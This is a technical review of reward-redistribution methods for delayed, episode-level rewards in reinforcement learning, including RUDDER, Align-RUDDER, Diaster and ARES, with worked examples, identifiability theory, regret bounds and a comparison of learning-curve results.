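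The network had to learn those predictions from the same noisy profits. It can do so faster than the agent could because the counters cost the same for every brand, so every repaired watch helps it learn their cost. Once it has, the unexplained variation in profit falls to a standard deviation of about 1.9, and about 6 watches of brand 0 would be enough to show that repairing them loses money. The figure of 6 watches is idealised. In Selvakumar's experiment, RUDDER took over 3,000 episodes on average to make the right decision 95% of the time, since the LSTM had to learn about counters, brands and prices from scratch.

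### What can go wrong with the forecast

RUDDER rewards each step by the change in predicted return, so a constant prediction error does no harm until the final correction, but a fluctuating one creates false rewards at every step. This is the main reason Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a network with a memory. A network that takes only the current state and action as input makes a new error with each prediction. If the true expected return stays at 50 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2, steps in which nothing happened receive rewards with a standard deviation of about 2.8. An LSTM bases consecutive predictions on nearly the same memory, so their errors are similar and mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

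Another problem, which RUDDER calls *explaining away*, comes from the state itself. The last state of a watch episode includes the brand, the final counters and whether the agent repaired the watch. A network could predict the profit well from that state alone. The prediction would then jump at the last step, and the repair would get no credit. RUDDER therefore feeds the network the differences between successive states. The repair then appears only at the step where it happens, so the network has to remember it. Training also penalises prediction errors at every step, not just at the end, so the network does better if it predicts the profit as early as possible. In Selvakumar's version, the average error over all steps has half the weight of the error at the end.

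Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two general techniques for tracing a network's output back to its inputs, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They preferred differences between predictions because the other two use information from later in the episode, which can make the reward for a given step vary a lot. They still warned that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. In their experiments with Atari games, they cut the episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

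### Learning from a few demonstrations

An LSTM needs many episodes, including good ones. In a hard task, the agent may never produce a good episode by itself. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2022), in *Align-RUDDER*, assume that somebody can supply a handful of successful demonstrations, and replace the LSTM with a technique from biology. To compare related proteins, biologists write them as strings of letters and line them up, inserting gaps where necessary, so that the parts they have in common stand in the same column. Patil and colleagues do the same with demonstrations:

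1. They group similar changes of state into *events*, so that each demonstration becomes a string of events.
2. They set a score for matching an event with itself, equal to 1 divided by its share of all events in the demonstrations. Matching two different events costs a small penalty.
3. Standard alignment software lines up the demonstrations to get the highest total score.
4. The columns of the alignment become a *profile*, which lists how well each event fits at each position.
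5. As the agent acts, the program aligns the episode so far with the profile. The reward for a step is the resulting change in the alignment score, scaled to the size of the demonstrations' returns.

For example, two demonstrations might be WWKWD and WKWWWD, where W is a walking step, K is picking up a key and D is opening a door. Walking makes up 7 of the 11 events, so a matched W scores 11/7 ≈ 1.6. K and D occur twice each, so a matched K or D scores 11/2 = 5.5. An agent therefore gets 3.5 times as much for picking up the key at the right point as for a matched walking step.

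As in RUDDER, these differences telescope, and a correction at the end makes up the rest of the actual return. Two demonstrations can be enough for an alignment, which needs no bad episodes for contrast. In a small test task with a key and a chest, with models trained on two to ten episodes, alignment gave above-average rewards to 96% of the important steps, compared with 46% for the LSTM.

The drawback is that the proxy reward now measures how closely the agent follows the demonstrators. Patil and colleagues assume that all demonstrations follow the same underlying strategy. An agent that finds a different and better one gets little reward along the way and has to wait for the correction at the end, which is the delayed reward the method was supposed to remove. The scoring rule also treats rare events as important. This is often reasonable, but a demonstrator's harmless habit that is rare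 enough and occurs in every demonstration will receive as much reward as the key.

### Cutting the episode in two

Diaster, the method of Lin and colleagues, lies between RUDDER and least squares. It trains a recurrent network F that gives a score to any stretch of an episode. The program cuts a stored episode at a random point and adjusts F to reduce

(F(part before the cut) + F(part after the cut) − return)²

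With an empty stretch counting as 0, the reward for a step is then the difference that the step makes to the score of the episode so far:

F(episode up to and including the step) − F(episode before the step)

These differences telescope to F of the whole episode, as RUDDER's do. But RUDDER's prediction halfway through an episode includes what the agent will probably earn later, while F is meant to score only what has happened so far.

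Lin and colleagues argue that the cuts make the problem easier, since the program has to divide the return between only two parts, and a single episode of 1,000 steps supplies 1,000 possible places to cut. The X-Y-Z data give some reason for caution. Cutting ZZZZ in the middle gives F(ZZ) = 4, which is correct. Cutting it after the first move gives F(Z) + F(ZZZ) = 8, which F(Z) = 2 and F(ZZZ) = 6 satisfy, but so do F(Z) = 5 and F(ZZZ) = 3. Cutting XYZZ before its last move doesn't settle which pair is right, because it adds another unknown, F(XYZ). Each cut adds an equation, but usually also new stretches to score. Least squares, by contrast, determined that Z = 2 from the same three returns. In practice, the method has to rely on the network's tendency to give similar stretches similar scores to choose among the scores that fit.

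If F(Z) is 5, the four moves of ZZZZ earn 5, −1, −1 and 5. The total is right, but an agent would learn little from these numbers. Diaster's last step fixes this by training another network to predict the differences from only the current state and action. Its best prediction for a given state-action pair is the average of the differences for that pair. The six Zs in the data earn 5, −1, −1, 5 in one episode and −1, 5 in the other, which average to 2, and on these data the average is 2 whatever the value of F(Z). The rewards for X and Y average out to two numbers that add up to 2. So here Diaster gives the same answer as least squares, with the same uncertainty about X and Y.

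The agent's own learning algorithm also needs this last step. The difference in F depends on everything that happened earlier in the episode, so the same action in the same state can earn 3 points in one episode and 1 in another. SAC assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, so it treats this variation as noise, and the pattern of the noise shifts as the policy changes. Lin and colleagues also trained agents directly on the differences, and these agents did worse in all four tasks tested.

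However, the average depends on how the agent usually reaches a state. Suppose an action earns 3 if the agent arrived by one route and 1 if it arrived by another. The average is 2.8 under a policy that takes the first route 90% of the time, and 1.2 under one that takes it 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues define the proxy reward as the average under the current policy, and prove that for this policy the expected proxy return matches the true one, up to the fitting error. When the policy changes, the average has to be recomputed. Their program samples from all stored episodes, most of which may come from earlier policies, so it computes a somewhat different average from the one in the proof.

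The number of cuts is adjustable. With no cuts, F is trained only to predict whole returns and gets no training signal for how to score the parts. With a cut after every step, the method becomes ordinary least squares. Lin and colleagues got their best results with one or five cuts.

### Reading credit from attention

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict returns from complete episodes. A transformer bases each prediction on a weighted mix of information from all the items it has read, and these weights are called *attention*. To get the reward for one step, Holmes and Chi run the episode through the trained network again, but set the attention to every other step to zero when calculating the final prediction. The network's output is that step's reward.

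The method, ARES, works from a fixed collection of episodes, which may come from an agent that acted at random. For the Hopper task, the random collection had only 2,000 time steps. ARES stores each step's recovered reward in a table before the new agent starts training. During training, the agent receives the reward stored for the state-action pair closest to its current one.

Unlike the other methods based on sequence models, ARES doesn't make the rewards add up to the return or even to the predicted return. Further layers turn the mix into the prediction, and they may process a single step differently from the mix. If these layers just add 0.5 to their input, the predicted return includes the 0.5 once, but the rewards for 1,000 steps include it 1,000 times. As with the rescaled returns in IRCR, this favours longer episodes in tasks where episodes can end early. Holmes and Chi divide all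 rewards by the largest one, which doesn't remove such a constant. They report a related failure in LSTM-based methods, in which an agent circles forever through a state with a misplaced positive reward.

Attention is also a doubtful measure of what a step earned. Normally the weights in an episode add up to 1, so a step in a 20-step episode gets on average 50 times as much attention as one in a 1,000-step episode, even if the two steps are identical. And a step can help predict the return without having caused it. A robot lying on the floor is a good sign of a low score, but the mistake came earlier, when it lost its balance. RUDDER would lower its prediction as soon as the robot started to tip over, whereas nothing in ARES makes it give more credit to the stumble than to the fall.

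Holmes and Chi claim no theoretical guarantee for the rewards and justify the method only by its practical results. Those results were good in many tasks, and the method needs very little data. But the table never changes, so nothing corrects a wrong reward once the agent starts exploiting it. An agent that moves far from the stored episodes also keeps receiving the reward of the nearest stored pair.

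### Learning which variables matter

Any flexible model can also rely on parts of the state that have nothing to do with the score. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) address this in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, *generative return decomposition*, models how an episode is generated. It treats the state as a list of separate variables and learns on-off switches for which variables and parts of the action affect the reward, and which affect the next state. The reward model then uses only the variables that directly affect the reward. The agent's policy takes these as input, along with any others that influence them over time.

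In the watch shop, the model should learn to ignore, say, the weather in another country, even if it happened to correlate with profits in the first 50 episodes. The switches are also easier to inspect than the memory of an LSTM. But the method returns to the assumption that the return is a sum of step rewards, and it fits them to the return much as least squares does. Even if we know that the reward depends on the agent's move, we still can't tell how X and Y divide their 2 points.

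### The variants of 2026

The most recent methods still concentrate credit on a few steps, but several no longer train a network to predict the return. *RREDCoT*, the closest of them to RUDDER, applies the difference of Q-values to whole segments of a language model's reasoning. When the final score is 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability of a correct answer, which the method can estimate if it has a small set of reference answers. A segment that raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.7 receives a credit of 0.4.

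Selvakumar looks for the decisive steps directly. In the watch shop, the program counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, and uses a statistical test to find which parts the action controls. It correctly identified the repair as the only thing the agent controls, then averaged the full return for each brand and decision. On average, this took less than half as many episodes as RUDDER. The averages still contain all the noise from the counters, so the agent's gain is knowing which step to look at. Selvakumar didn't compare the method with a plain Monte Carlo table, which would average the same returns for that decision.

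The test isn't feasible for a language model that works with free text, so for that case Selvakumar assumes that the important turns are those in which a tool call changes something. The program compares the text output of these calls with the text at the end of the run and picks the six turns whose output is most similar. Training then gives these turns more weight. If all six are equally similar, each of their words counts about 3.3 times as much as a word elsewhere. The weights are never negative, so training on a failed run discourages every turn, including good ones, and discourages the selected turns most. Similarity to the final text is also weak evidence that a tool call caused the outcome.

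In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) reads the episode afterwards and names the earlier events that contributed to each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for mining a diamond, and the model names making a pickaxe (0.6) and finding a cave (0.2). The program divides the 10 points in proportion, so the pickaxe gets 7.5 and the cave 2.5. Only the proportions matter, so a single event with a weight of 0.3 would get all 10 points. The program can then repeat this for the pickaxe and pass its 7.5 points on to collecting wood and iron. The pickaxe then keeps nothing, so the permitted number of rounds strongly affects where the reward ends up.

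The total never changes, so the result is strictly return-equivalent even if the explanations are wrong. As with Selvakumar's weights, a positive score can't produce a negative reward for a harmful step. The novelty is that the information comes from a language model, which may already encode the fact that pickaxes need iron and can apply it after a single episode, without comparing that episode with others. But the returns have no influence on the explanations. If the explanations are wrong about how a task works, low scores won't correct them, and the model may keep crediting the wrong steps for as long as the agent trains.

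## Theory: what end-of-episode returns can and cannot determine

A method that stores a million steps may have only a thousand returns to fit. Lin and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. In Hopper, where a state is 11 numbers and an action is 3, a reward network of that size has about 70,000 adjustable weights. Ren and colleagues call the problem *ill-posed* because there are so many fewer returns than steps, though only some of the resulting ambiguity is harmful.

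### Rewards that fit every return

The X-Y-Z data show the harmful kind. Step rewards of 3 for X, −1 for Y and 2 for Z fit all three returns exactly, and so do the true rewards of 1, 1 and 2. The two sets predict different returns for episodes that the agent hasn't tried yet.

| Episode | Total under (1, 1, 2) | Total under (3, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| XYXY | 4 | 4 |
| XYZZ | 6 | 6 |
| ZZZZ | 8 | 8 |
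| XXXX (not yet tried) | 4 | 12 |
| YYYY (not yet tried) | 4 | −4 |

An agent trained on the second set of rewards would play XXXX, which has a predicted return of 12 but a true return of 4. The best episode is ZZZZ, which has a return of 8 under both sets. The agent therefore gets only half the return it could have, even though the second set gives the correct return for every stored episode.

The three returns provide only two independent pieces of evidence. XYZZ contains half the moves of XYXY and half the moves of ZZZZ, so its return had to be (4 + 8)/2 = 6. If the score is an exact sum over steps, the data determine a new episode's return only if its counts of state-action pairs are a linear combination of the counts in stored episodes. Here that is true of all episodes with as many Xs as Ys, and no others, and more runs of ZZZZ would not change this.

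A single run of XXXX, however, determines both rewards. It returns 4, so X is worth 1, and since X and Y together are worth 2, Y is also worth 1.

Without that run, a method must use some other rule to choose among the exact fits, such as the preference for smooth rewards built into RRD's variance penalty. Every exact fit gives 1 + t to X, 1 − t to Y and 2 to Z, for some number t. The variances of the step rewards within the three episodes are then t², 0.25 + t²/2 and 0. They are smallest at t = 0, so the smoothest fit is (1, 1, 2), which is correct. But if the true rewards had been (3, −1, 2), the three returns would have been the same and the rule would still have selected (1, 1, 2). The agent would then choose ZZZZ, which earns 8 points, over XXXX, which earns 12. Smoothness is an assumption about the task, and these returns provide no evidence for or against it.

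### Ambiguity that does no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. A source of data is good enough to answer a question if any two reward functions that would produce the same data give the same answer. The paper applies the test to expert demonstrations and to comparisons between episodes, assuming unlimited data, but the test works for returns as well.

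If the agent has seen the return of every possible episode, any two sets of step rewards that fit these returns give every policy the same expected total. The returns are therefore enough to find the policy with the highest expected total, but they may not be enough to determine the step rewards. For example, a robot gripper might have to close before it can lift, and always lift after closing. If closing earns 0 and lifting earns 5, every episode has the same return as it would if they earned 5 and 0, or 105 and −100. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent maximises the plain total. The ambiguity about XXXX was harmful because the agent could play XXXX but hadn't.

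#### Potential-based shaping

The gripper's alternative rewards are a case of *potential-based shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential works like altitude: the agent gains reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down. In the gripper example with γ = 1, the closed gripper has a potential of 105 and every other state has 0. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are optimal, as Skalse and colleagues recount. The reason is that the added terms telescope. Their discounted sum over an episode is

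(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

and the agent has no influence over its starting state s₀. The result requires a potential of zero in every state that ends an episode, and the agent has to discount with the same γ that appears in the formula. It doesn't require Φ to be sensible.

A proxy reward can order all individual steps correctly and still give the worse policy a higher total. Suppose one policy earns 3 and then 0, while another earns 2 and then 2. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the steps but changes the totals from 3 and 4 to 9 and 8, so the first policy now ranks above the second.

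Doubling all rewards never changes which policy has the highest return, but it can affect an algorithm like SAC, because SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. If the bonus has a weight of 1 and one of two final actions is worth 1 point more than the other, the ideal agent under this objective picks the better action 73% of the time. With doubled rewards, it does so 88% of the time. Shaping doesn't have this effect because it shifts the values of both actions equally. Lin and colleagues set a target level of randomness for SAC, and the algorithm adjusts the weight to meet it, which should offset most changes of scale.

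#### Return equivalence

RUDDER's guarantee that the best policies stay the best requires fewer assumptions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume only that γ = 1 and that episodes end. This is enough because the correction after the last step preserves each episode's total reward.

With γ = 1, RUDDER's redistribution is a form of shaping, if the potential can depend on the whole episode so far. The potential is the current forecast of the return, and at the end the agent receives the return minus the last forecast. Arjona-Medina and colleagues contrast their method with shaping, which they say keeps the original reward and can therefore leave learning exponentially slow. That seems right for a potential fixed in advance, but a good forecast cancels most of the reward at the end of the episode.

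Arjona-Medina and colleagues are more cautious about whether the agent finds an optimal policy. They expect that the combined learning of forecasts and Q-values can be proved to converge under standard assumptions, but they say that proving convergence to an optimal policy is difficult, because a stable end point may not be optimal.

#### Values that differ only by state

Diaster satisfies a different condition. Lin and colleagues show that it's enough if the Q-values under the proxy reward have the form

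proxy Q(s,a) = true Q(s,a) + δ(s)

where δ(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. In any given state, all actions then look better or worse by the same amount, so the agent makes the same choice. The condition also works for algorithms that adjust the probabilities of actions gradually, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the expected adjustment unchanged. Optimal redistribution in RUDDER meets this condition too.

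The argument that Diaster meets it goes as follows. F scores any stretch of an episode, and the proxy reward for a step is the average increase in F at that step. From a given state and action onwards, the expected proxy rewards therefore add up to the expected value of F for the whole episode minus F for the part before the current step. If F for the whole episode equals the actual return, this sum equals the expected true reward still to come plus the average difference between the true reward already earned and F's score for it. The current action can't change what has already happened, so this average difference depends only on the state.

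This proof assumes γ = 1, an exact sum over steps, and averages computed for the agent's current policy. It becomes approximate when it replaces the return with F of the whole episode, and the resulting error can depend on the action. Suppose F is correct for all episodes except those in which the agent jumps over a particular gap, where its value is 10 too high. Jumping there then looks 10 points better than it is. If these jumps are rare in the data, the average error of F remains small. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy will be "nearly optimal", but they give no bound on how far from optimal it can be.

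### The discounting mismatch

Ren et al. and Lin et al. fit the proxy reward to the undiscounted total, then train the agent with γ = 0.99. This discount reduces 10 points at step 100 to about 3.7, so the agent is trained to choose 8 points at step 0 instead.

The mismatch would also affect an agent that saw the true step rewards, so it doesn't come from errors in the proxy reward, and a benchmark that compares that agent with one trained on the proxy wouldn't reveal it. It affects decisions whose consequences arrive a hundred or more steps later. A robot that receives about the same reward for every stride loses little reward because of the mismatch.

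Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, study this gap between the training objective and the score. A result by Blackwell guarantees that above a critical discount factor, the best discounted policy also has the highest total. In the example with 8 and 10 points, the critical factor is about 0.998, where γ¹⁰⁰ reaches 0.8. However, raising γ can make learning unstable. In Tessler and Mannor's experiments with Hopper, this happened at values above about 0.99, where agents did best. With smaller values, agents didn't plan far enough ahead.

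In one task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle in the middle, where it gives −0.5. The best possible total is −6.5. With a discount factor γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11.

Tessler and Mannor prove that for any γ above zero, some substitute reward makes the discounted sum rank episodes in the same order as the undiscounted total. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ gives one such substitute, because it cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies the reward at step 999 by about 23,000. The substitute also generally has to depend on the time step, which isn't an input to a reward network that takes only the state and action. Their algorithm learns a substitute by comparing the true reward remaining from various points in different episodes. Under episodic feedback, the agent doesn't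 have those partial sums.

#### How discounting makes harmless errors harmful

The gripper's rewards of 105 for closing and −100 for lifting caused no harm when the return was an undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99, the two steps are together worth 105 − 99 = 6 points, while the true rewards would give 4.95. Suppose the robot could instead spend the two steps sorting parts, for 2.6 points each. Sorting has the higher true total, 5.2 against 5, and an agent with the true rewards would choose it even with discounting. An agent with the proxy reward would keep lifting, because it values sorting at 5.17 and closing and lifting at 6.

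The general reason is that returns can't detect shaping with γ = 1, whereas an agent that discounts is indifferent only to shaping with its own γ. The difference between the two follows from

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The 1999 result shows that the part in square brackets is harmless. The rest is a real bonus for every state the agent enters, equal to 1% of the potential when γ = 0.99. For the closed gripper, that is 1.05 points, the difference between 4.95 and 6. A preference for smooth rewards would help here, because it would give closing and lifting 2.5 points each, and the agent would choose to sort parts.

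### Guarantees for learning from returns

An agent can provably learn from returns alone if several strong assumptions hold. Efroni and colleagues assume finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), episodes of fixed length H, step rewards that lie between 0 and 1 either on average or with noise included, and an episode score that is exactly the sum of those rewards. They measure performance by total regret over K episodes, which is how much less reward the agent collects in expectation than the best policy would.

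All their bounds grow with √K, so the bound on average regret per episode shrinks towards zero and halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithms differ in the prior knowledge and computation they require. The last column below is a rough calculation for 100 states, 5 actions and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent cannot lose more than 100 points per episode, so a bound on average regret is informative only once it falls below 100.

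| Method | Knows how the environment behaves? | Bound on total regret | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (computationally hard) | yes | SAH√K | 250,000 episodes |
| Random noise on the rewards | yes | (SA)^(3/2) H√K | 125 million episodes |
| Random noise on the rewards | no | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K | 1.25 trillion episodes |

Real agents may learn much faster than these worst-case guarantees imply. The guarantees show that learning is possible in principle, but not that a thousand episodes are enough.

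The bounds also show roughly how much harder learning becomes without step rewards. With step rewards, the best achievable regret is about H√(SAK). The first bound in the table is √(SA) times as large, which in the example means 500 times as many episodes for the same average regret. Part of this gap may come from the analysis, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

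#### Why these algorithms would try XXXX

The first algorithm estimates the step rewards by least squares, then adds a bonus to each policy's predicted return. The bonus is large if the stored returns provide little information about the episodes the policy would produce. The agent follows the policy with the highest sum.

The X-Y-Z data show how this works, after halving all rewards to fit the assumed range. With the algorithm's own constants and an allowed failure probability of 10%, the values after three episodes are:

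| Plan | Estimated return | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXX or YYYY | 1.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| ZZZZ | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

The agent next tries XXXX or YYYY, and either one determines the values of X and Y. The bonuses are very conservative, given that no episode can return more than 4, which is one reason the guarantees require so many episodes.

Finding the policy with the highest sum is computationally hard in larger problems, so the other two algorithms use *Thompson sampling*. Before each episode, they add random noise to the estimated rewards and find the best policy for these noisy rewards. The noise is largest where the data leave the rewards undetermined, so it often moves the rewards for X and Y in opposite directions, and the agent eventually tries one without the other. If the agent also doesn't know how the environment behaves, the algorithms add a bonus for state-action pairs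 it has rarely tried.

#### When the feedback is only success or failure

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, drop the assumption that the score is a sum. Their agent learns only whether an episode succeeded, such as whether a robot folded a pile of clothes properly. They assume that the probability of success follows a logistic model:

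probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of known features of the episode. The agent has to learn the weights.

Even if z is a sum over steps, the best policy may need to depend on earlier steps. Suppose that before the last step, the agent can play safe, which leaves z unchanged, or gamble, which raises or lowers z by 2 with equal probability. If z is −3, playing safe succeeds 5% of the time and gambling 14%, so the agent should gamble. If z is 3, playing safe succeeds 95% of the time and gambling 86%, so it should play safe. The current state may be the same in both cases, so no proxy reward based only on the current state and action can express this difference unless the state also records how the episode has gone so far.

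Chatterji and colleagues prove that here too, with finite numbers of states and actions, total regret over N episodes grows with √N. The bound gets worse if the weights can be large, because almost all episodes may then succeed, or almost all may fail, and each additional outcome provides little information. Allowing z to range from −5 to 5 multiplies part of the bound by about 12.

However, the algorithm behind this result may take too much computation to run. An efficient version works only if z is a sum over steps, with separate features for different steps, and some policy can explore every combination of features. This version also uses a slowly shrinking share of its episodes for pure exploration, and its total regret grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes instead of four.

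### Why a low error doesn't guarantee low regret

The deep-learning methods have no such regret bounds. A researcher can instead check how well the proxy reward predicts returns on stored episodes, but the policy can still be bad even if those predictions are accurate.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 episodes, one of which is XXXX and the rest the three familiar kinds. The proxy reward (3, −1, 2) is wrong only about XXXX, by 8 points. Its mean squared error is 64/1,000 = 0.064, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.25 on returns between 4 and 8. Exact least squares would still find the true rewards, but a network could easily stop training with an error of this size. An agent that maximises this proxy reward plays XXXX and loses 4 of the 8 available points. If XXXX made up one episode in a million, the root-mean-square error would be 0.008 and the agent would still lose 4 points. So no average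 error above zero is small enough by itself to guarantee a good policy.

Bounding the error in a policy's predicted return requires an additional condition on how well the data cover the policy's episodes. If no episode is more than C times as likely under the policy as in the data, the error is at most √C times the typical error in the data. For XXXX in the first example, C is 1,000, and the bound is √1,000 × 0.253 = 8, which is exactly the error. C can be enormous in long episodes. For example, it exceeds 10⁴⁵ if a new policy makes each of its 1,000 actions 11% more likely than they were in the data. Assuming that scores are sums helps, because the agent then needs to have seen only the parts of an episode in suitable combinations, not the episode itself. But a neural network isn't guaranteed to combine the parts correctly.

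### What refitting repairs

In practice, the program keeps refitting the proxy reward to new episodes from the agent, which changes the picture. The regret of the agent's policy is the sum of three quantities:

1. how much the proxy reward underrates the best policy,
2. the best policy's predicted return minus that of the agent's policy,
3. how much the proxy reward overrates the agent's own policy.

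The second is zero or negative if the agent has found the policy with the highest proxy return. That leaves two sources of error, which refitting affects very differently.

Overrating tends to correct itself. If the proxy reward is (3, −1, 2) and the true reward is (1, 1, 2), the agent plays XXXX and gets 4 points instead of the predicted 12. The next exact fit gives the true rewards, and the agent switches to ZZZZ. When the store is large, the coverage condition bounds the remaining error. If 10 of 1,000 stored episodes come from the current policy, C is about 100 for that policy, so its predicted return is off by at most about ten times the typical error in the data.

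This correction does not happen when the proxy underrates an action. If the true rewards are (3, −1, 2) and the proxy rewards are (1, 1, 2), the agent plays ZZZZ and receives the 8 points the proxy predicted. It can repeat this forever, scoring 4 points below the best possible return each time, while the proxy fits every stored episode with zero error.

The bonus in the algorithm by Efroni and colleagues addresses this case. With high probability, it's large enough that the sum for the best policy is at least that policy's true return, so a low estimate can't make the agent overlook it. The regret then comes only from overrating the policies the agent follows, for which it keeps collecting returns. Efroni and colleagues use this argument to prove the first bound in the table above.

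The training loop for simulated robots shares only some of the features that this proof uses.

| Feature of the proof | Usual training with SAC on MuJoCo tasks |
|---|---|
| The score is a sum of step rewards | yes, by construction |
| New returns come from the current policy | yes |
| Finite numbers of states and actions | no |
| After each episode, an exact fit to all past returns | no, gradual updates on a sample of stored episodes |
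| The best policy for the current estimates, without discounting | no, gradual improvement with γ = 0.99 |
| A bonus for policies with uncertain returns | no |

SAC acts somewhat randomly, and in an easy problem this can replace the bonus. For example, if the true rewards are (3, −1, 2) and SAC happens to try ZZXZ, the return is 9 instead of the 7 predicted by the proxy reward, and the next exact fit raises the reward for X to 3. In a walking task, though, one unusual step among a thousand changes the return far less than returns normally vary. A better gait may also require many coordinated changes, each of which lowers the score on its own. So for these methods, there is good theoretical reason to expect refitting to reduce reward exploitation, but much less to expect it to find the best policy.

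The correction also applies only to the agent that produced the episodes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports that rewards learned alongside one policy can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. Its experiments use rewards learned from preferences between episodes, in small tabular environments and in continuous control. The severity of the failures depends on the reward model's design and on which episodes are in the data.

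The same thing could happen with rewards learned from returns. Suppose an agent has settled on ZZZZ, and its store has filled up and dropped all the early episodes. The remaining data determine only that Z is worth 2, so the network's rewards for X and Y can drift without increasing its error. The old agent would keep playing ZZZZ for some time, while a new agent that starts with random moves might find a reward of 3 for X and learn to play XXXX.

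## Learning curves: how agents trained on recovered rewards perform

We can't tell from theory how often such failures happen in practice. Most of the practical evidence comes from *learning curves*, which plot an agent's true return against the number of steps it has taken in the environment. In all the tasks below, the return is exactly the sum of the true step rewards.

### Results up to 2023

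When Ren and colleagues introduced RRD in 2021, they ran each method 30 times on each MuJoCo task. RRD used K = 64 and the same settings in every task. They compared it with RUDDER, IRCR and two methods that learn an extra reward without splitting the return, generative adversarial self-imitation learning (GASIL) and LIRPG. GASIL trains a classifier to tell the agent's best past episodes from its current ones, and rewards steps that resemble the best episodes. LIRPG learns a bonus to add to the environment's own reward, and adjusts it to raise the return.

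RRD generally learned faster than the others and ended with better policies. Part of this lead comes from reusing data and has little to do with the quality of the rewards. RRD can use each stored step many times, whereas GASIL and LIRPG need fresh episodes from the current policy, and Ren and colleagues say that RUDDER's return predictor does too. IRCR is a more informative comparison because it also runs on SAC. Ren and colleagues tested it with both the SAC settings its inventors had chosen and those used for RRD. The original settings were more stable in most tasks and RRD's were better in some, but IRCR didn't outperform RRD overall with either.

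The experiments also covered four Atari games, with five runs each and a deep Q-network as the agent. RRD beat all the other methods in three of the games. IRCR did best in the fourth, RoadRunner, possibly because IRCR has no reward network that must first learn to interpret images.

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared Diaster with RUDDER, IRCR and RRD on seven MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per task. RUDDER was far behind in all seven. Diaster learned faster than IRCR and RRD in most tasks, but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup, in which a robot lying on the ground has to get up. Lin and colleagues concede that Diaster's advantage isn't overwhelming. They left out HalfCheetah, which is one of the more demanding tests.

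### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xiao and Jiao tested their likelihood method on six tasks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Swimmer, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot from a simpler simulator. They compared it only with RRD, explaining that Ren and colleagues had already compared RRD with the other methods. They write in one place that their method consistently outperformed RRD, and in another that it did so on most of the MuJoCo tasks. They present the results in a single figure and don't give the number of runs.

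They attribute the gains to the correlation between consecutive step rewards, which their method is supposed to exploit. They measured this correlation at 0.92 in Hopper, 0.88 in Walker2d and 0.78 in Humanoid, the three tasks they single out for marked gains. But they didn't run the method on the tasks where they had measured almost no correlation, such as Reacher (0.01) and Pusher (0.02). If the method also beat RRD there, the explanation would be wrong. There is already reason to doubt it, because the leave-one-out targets provide no separate evidence about individual steps.

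Holmes and Chi tested ARES in 13 settings. Three are small tasks: CliffWalking (crossing a grid without falling off a cliff), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). The other ten combine five MuJoCo tasks with two learning algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from recent steps. In each setting, they trained ten agents on ARES rewards recovered from the data of an agent that acted at random, and ten on rewards recovered from the whole training history of an agent that gradually became good at the task. They compared these with agents trained on either the lump sum at the end or the true step reward.

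When ARES recovered rewards from a learning agent's data, agents trained on those rewards came fairly close to the performance of agents trained on the true step reward in ten settings. They were weak in HalfCheetah with both algorithms and in Swimmer with PPO. When ARES used random data, agents trained on its rewards did better than agents trained on the lump sum in seven settings, matched them in four and did worse in two (Swimmer with SAC and Walker2d with PPO).

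The random data for HalfCheetah had only 2,000 steps. Episodes in that task always last 1,000 steps, so ARES had to recover the reward from two returns, which no method could do reliably. Holmes and Chi noticed the problem in Swimmer and collected 20,000 steps there, but they didn't do the same for HalfCheetah. ARES's failure on HalfCheetah data from a learning agent is more informative, because that dataset had 5 million steps, or about 5,000 returns.

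The learning agent's data also gives ARES an advantage that a real user wouldn't have. In almost all of these environments, agents trained on the lump sum barely improved within a million steps, so the agent that became an expert must in most cases have learned from the true step reward. A user with access to that reward wouldn't need ARES. The results with random data are closer to the actual problem, and Holmes and Chi consider them more remarkable.

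The most recent study, *SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), uses a policy built from a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. After each episode, the program fits a linear formula that predicts the return from the state, the change in state and the effort of the action at each step. Another network then learns to reproduce the formula's pattern of high and low scores across the steps from the activity inside the policy network. The program converts this network's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each step receives its share of the return. The step rewards therefore always add up to the return, even when the shares are inaccurate.

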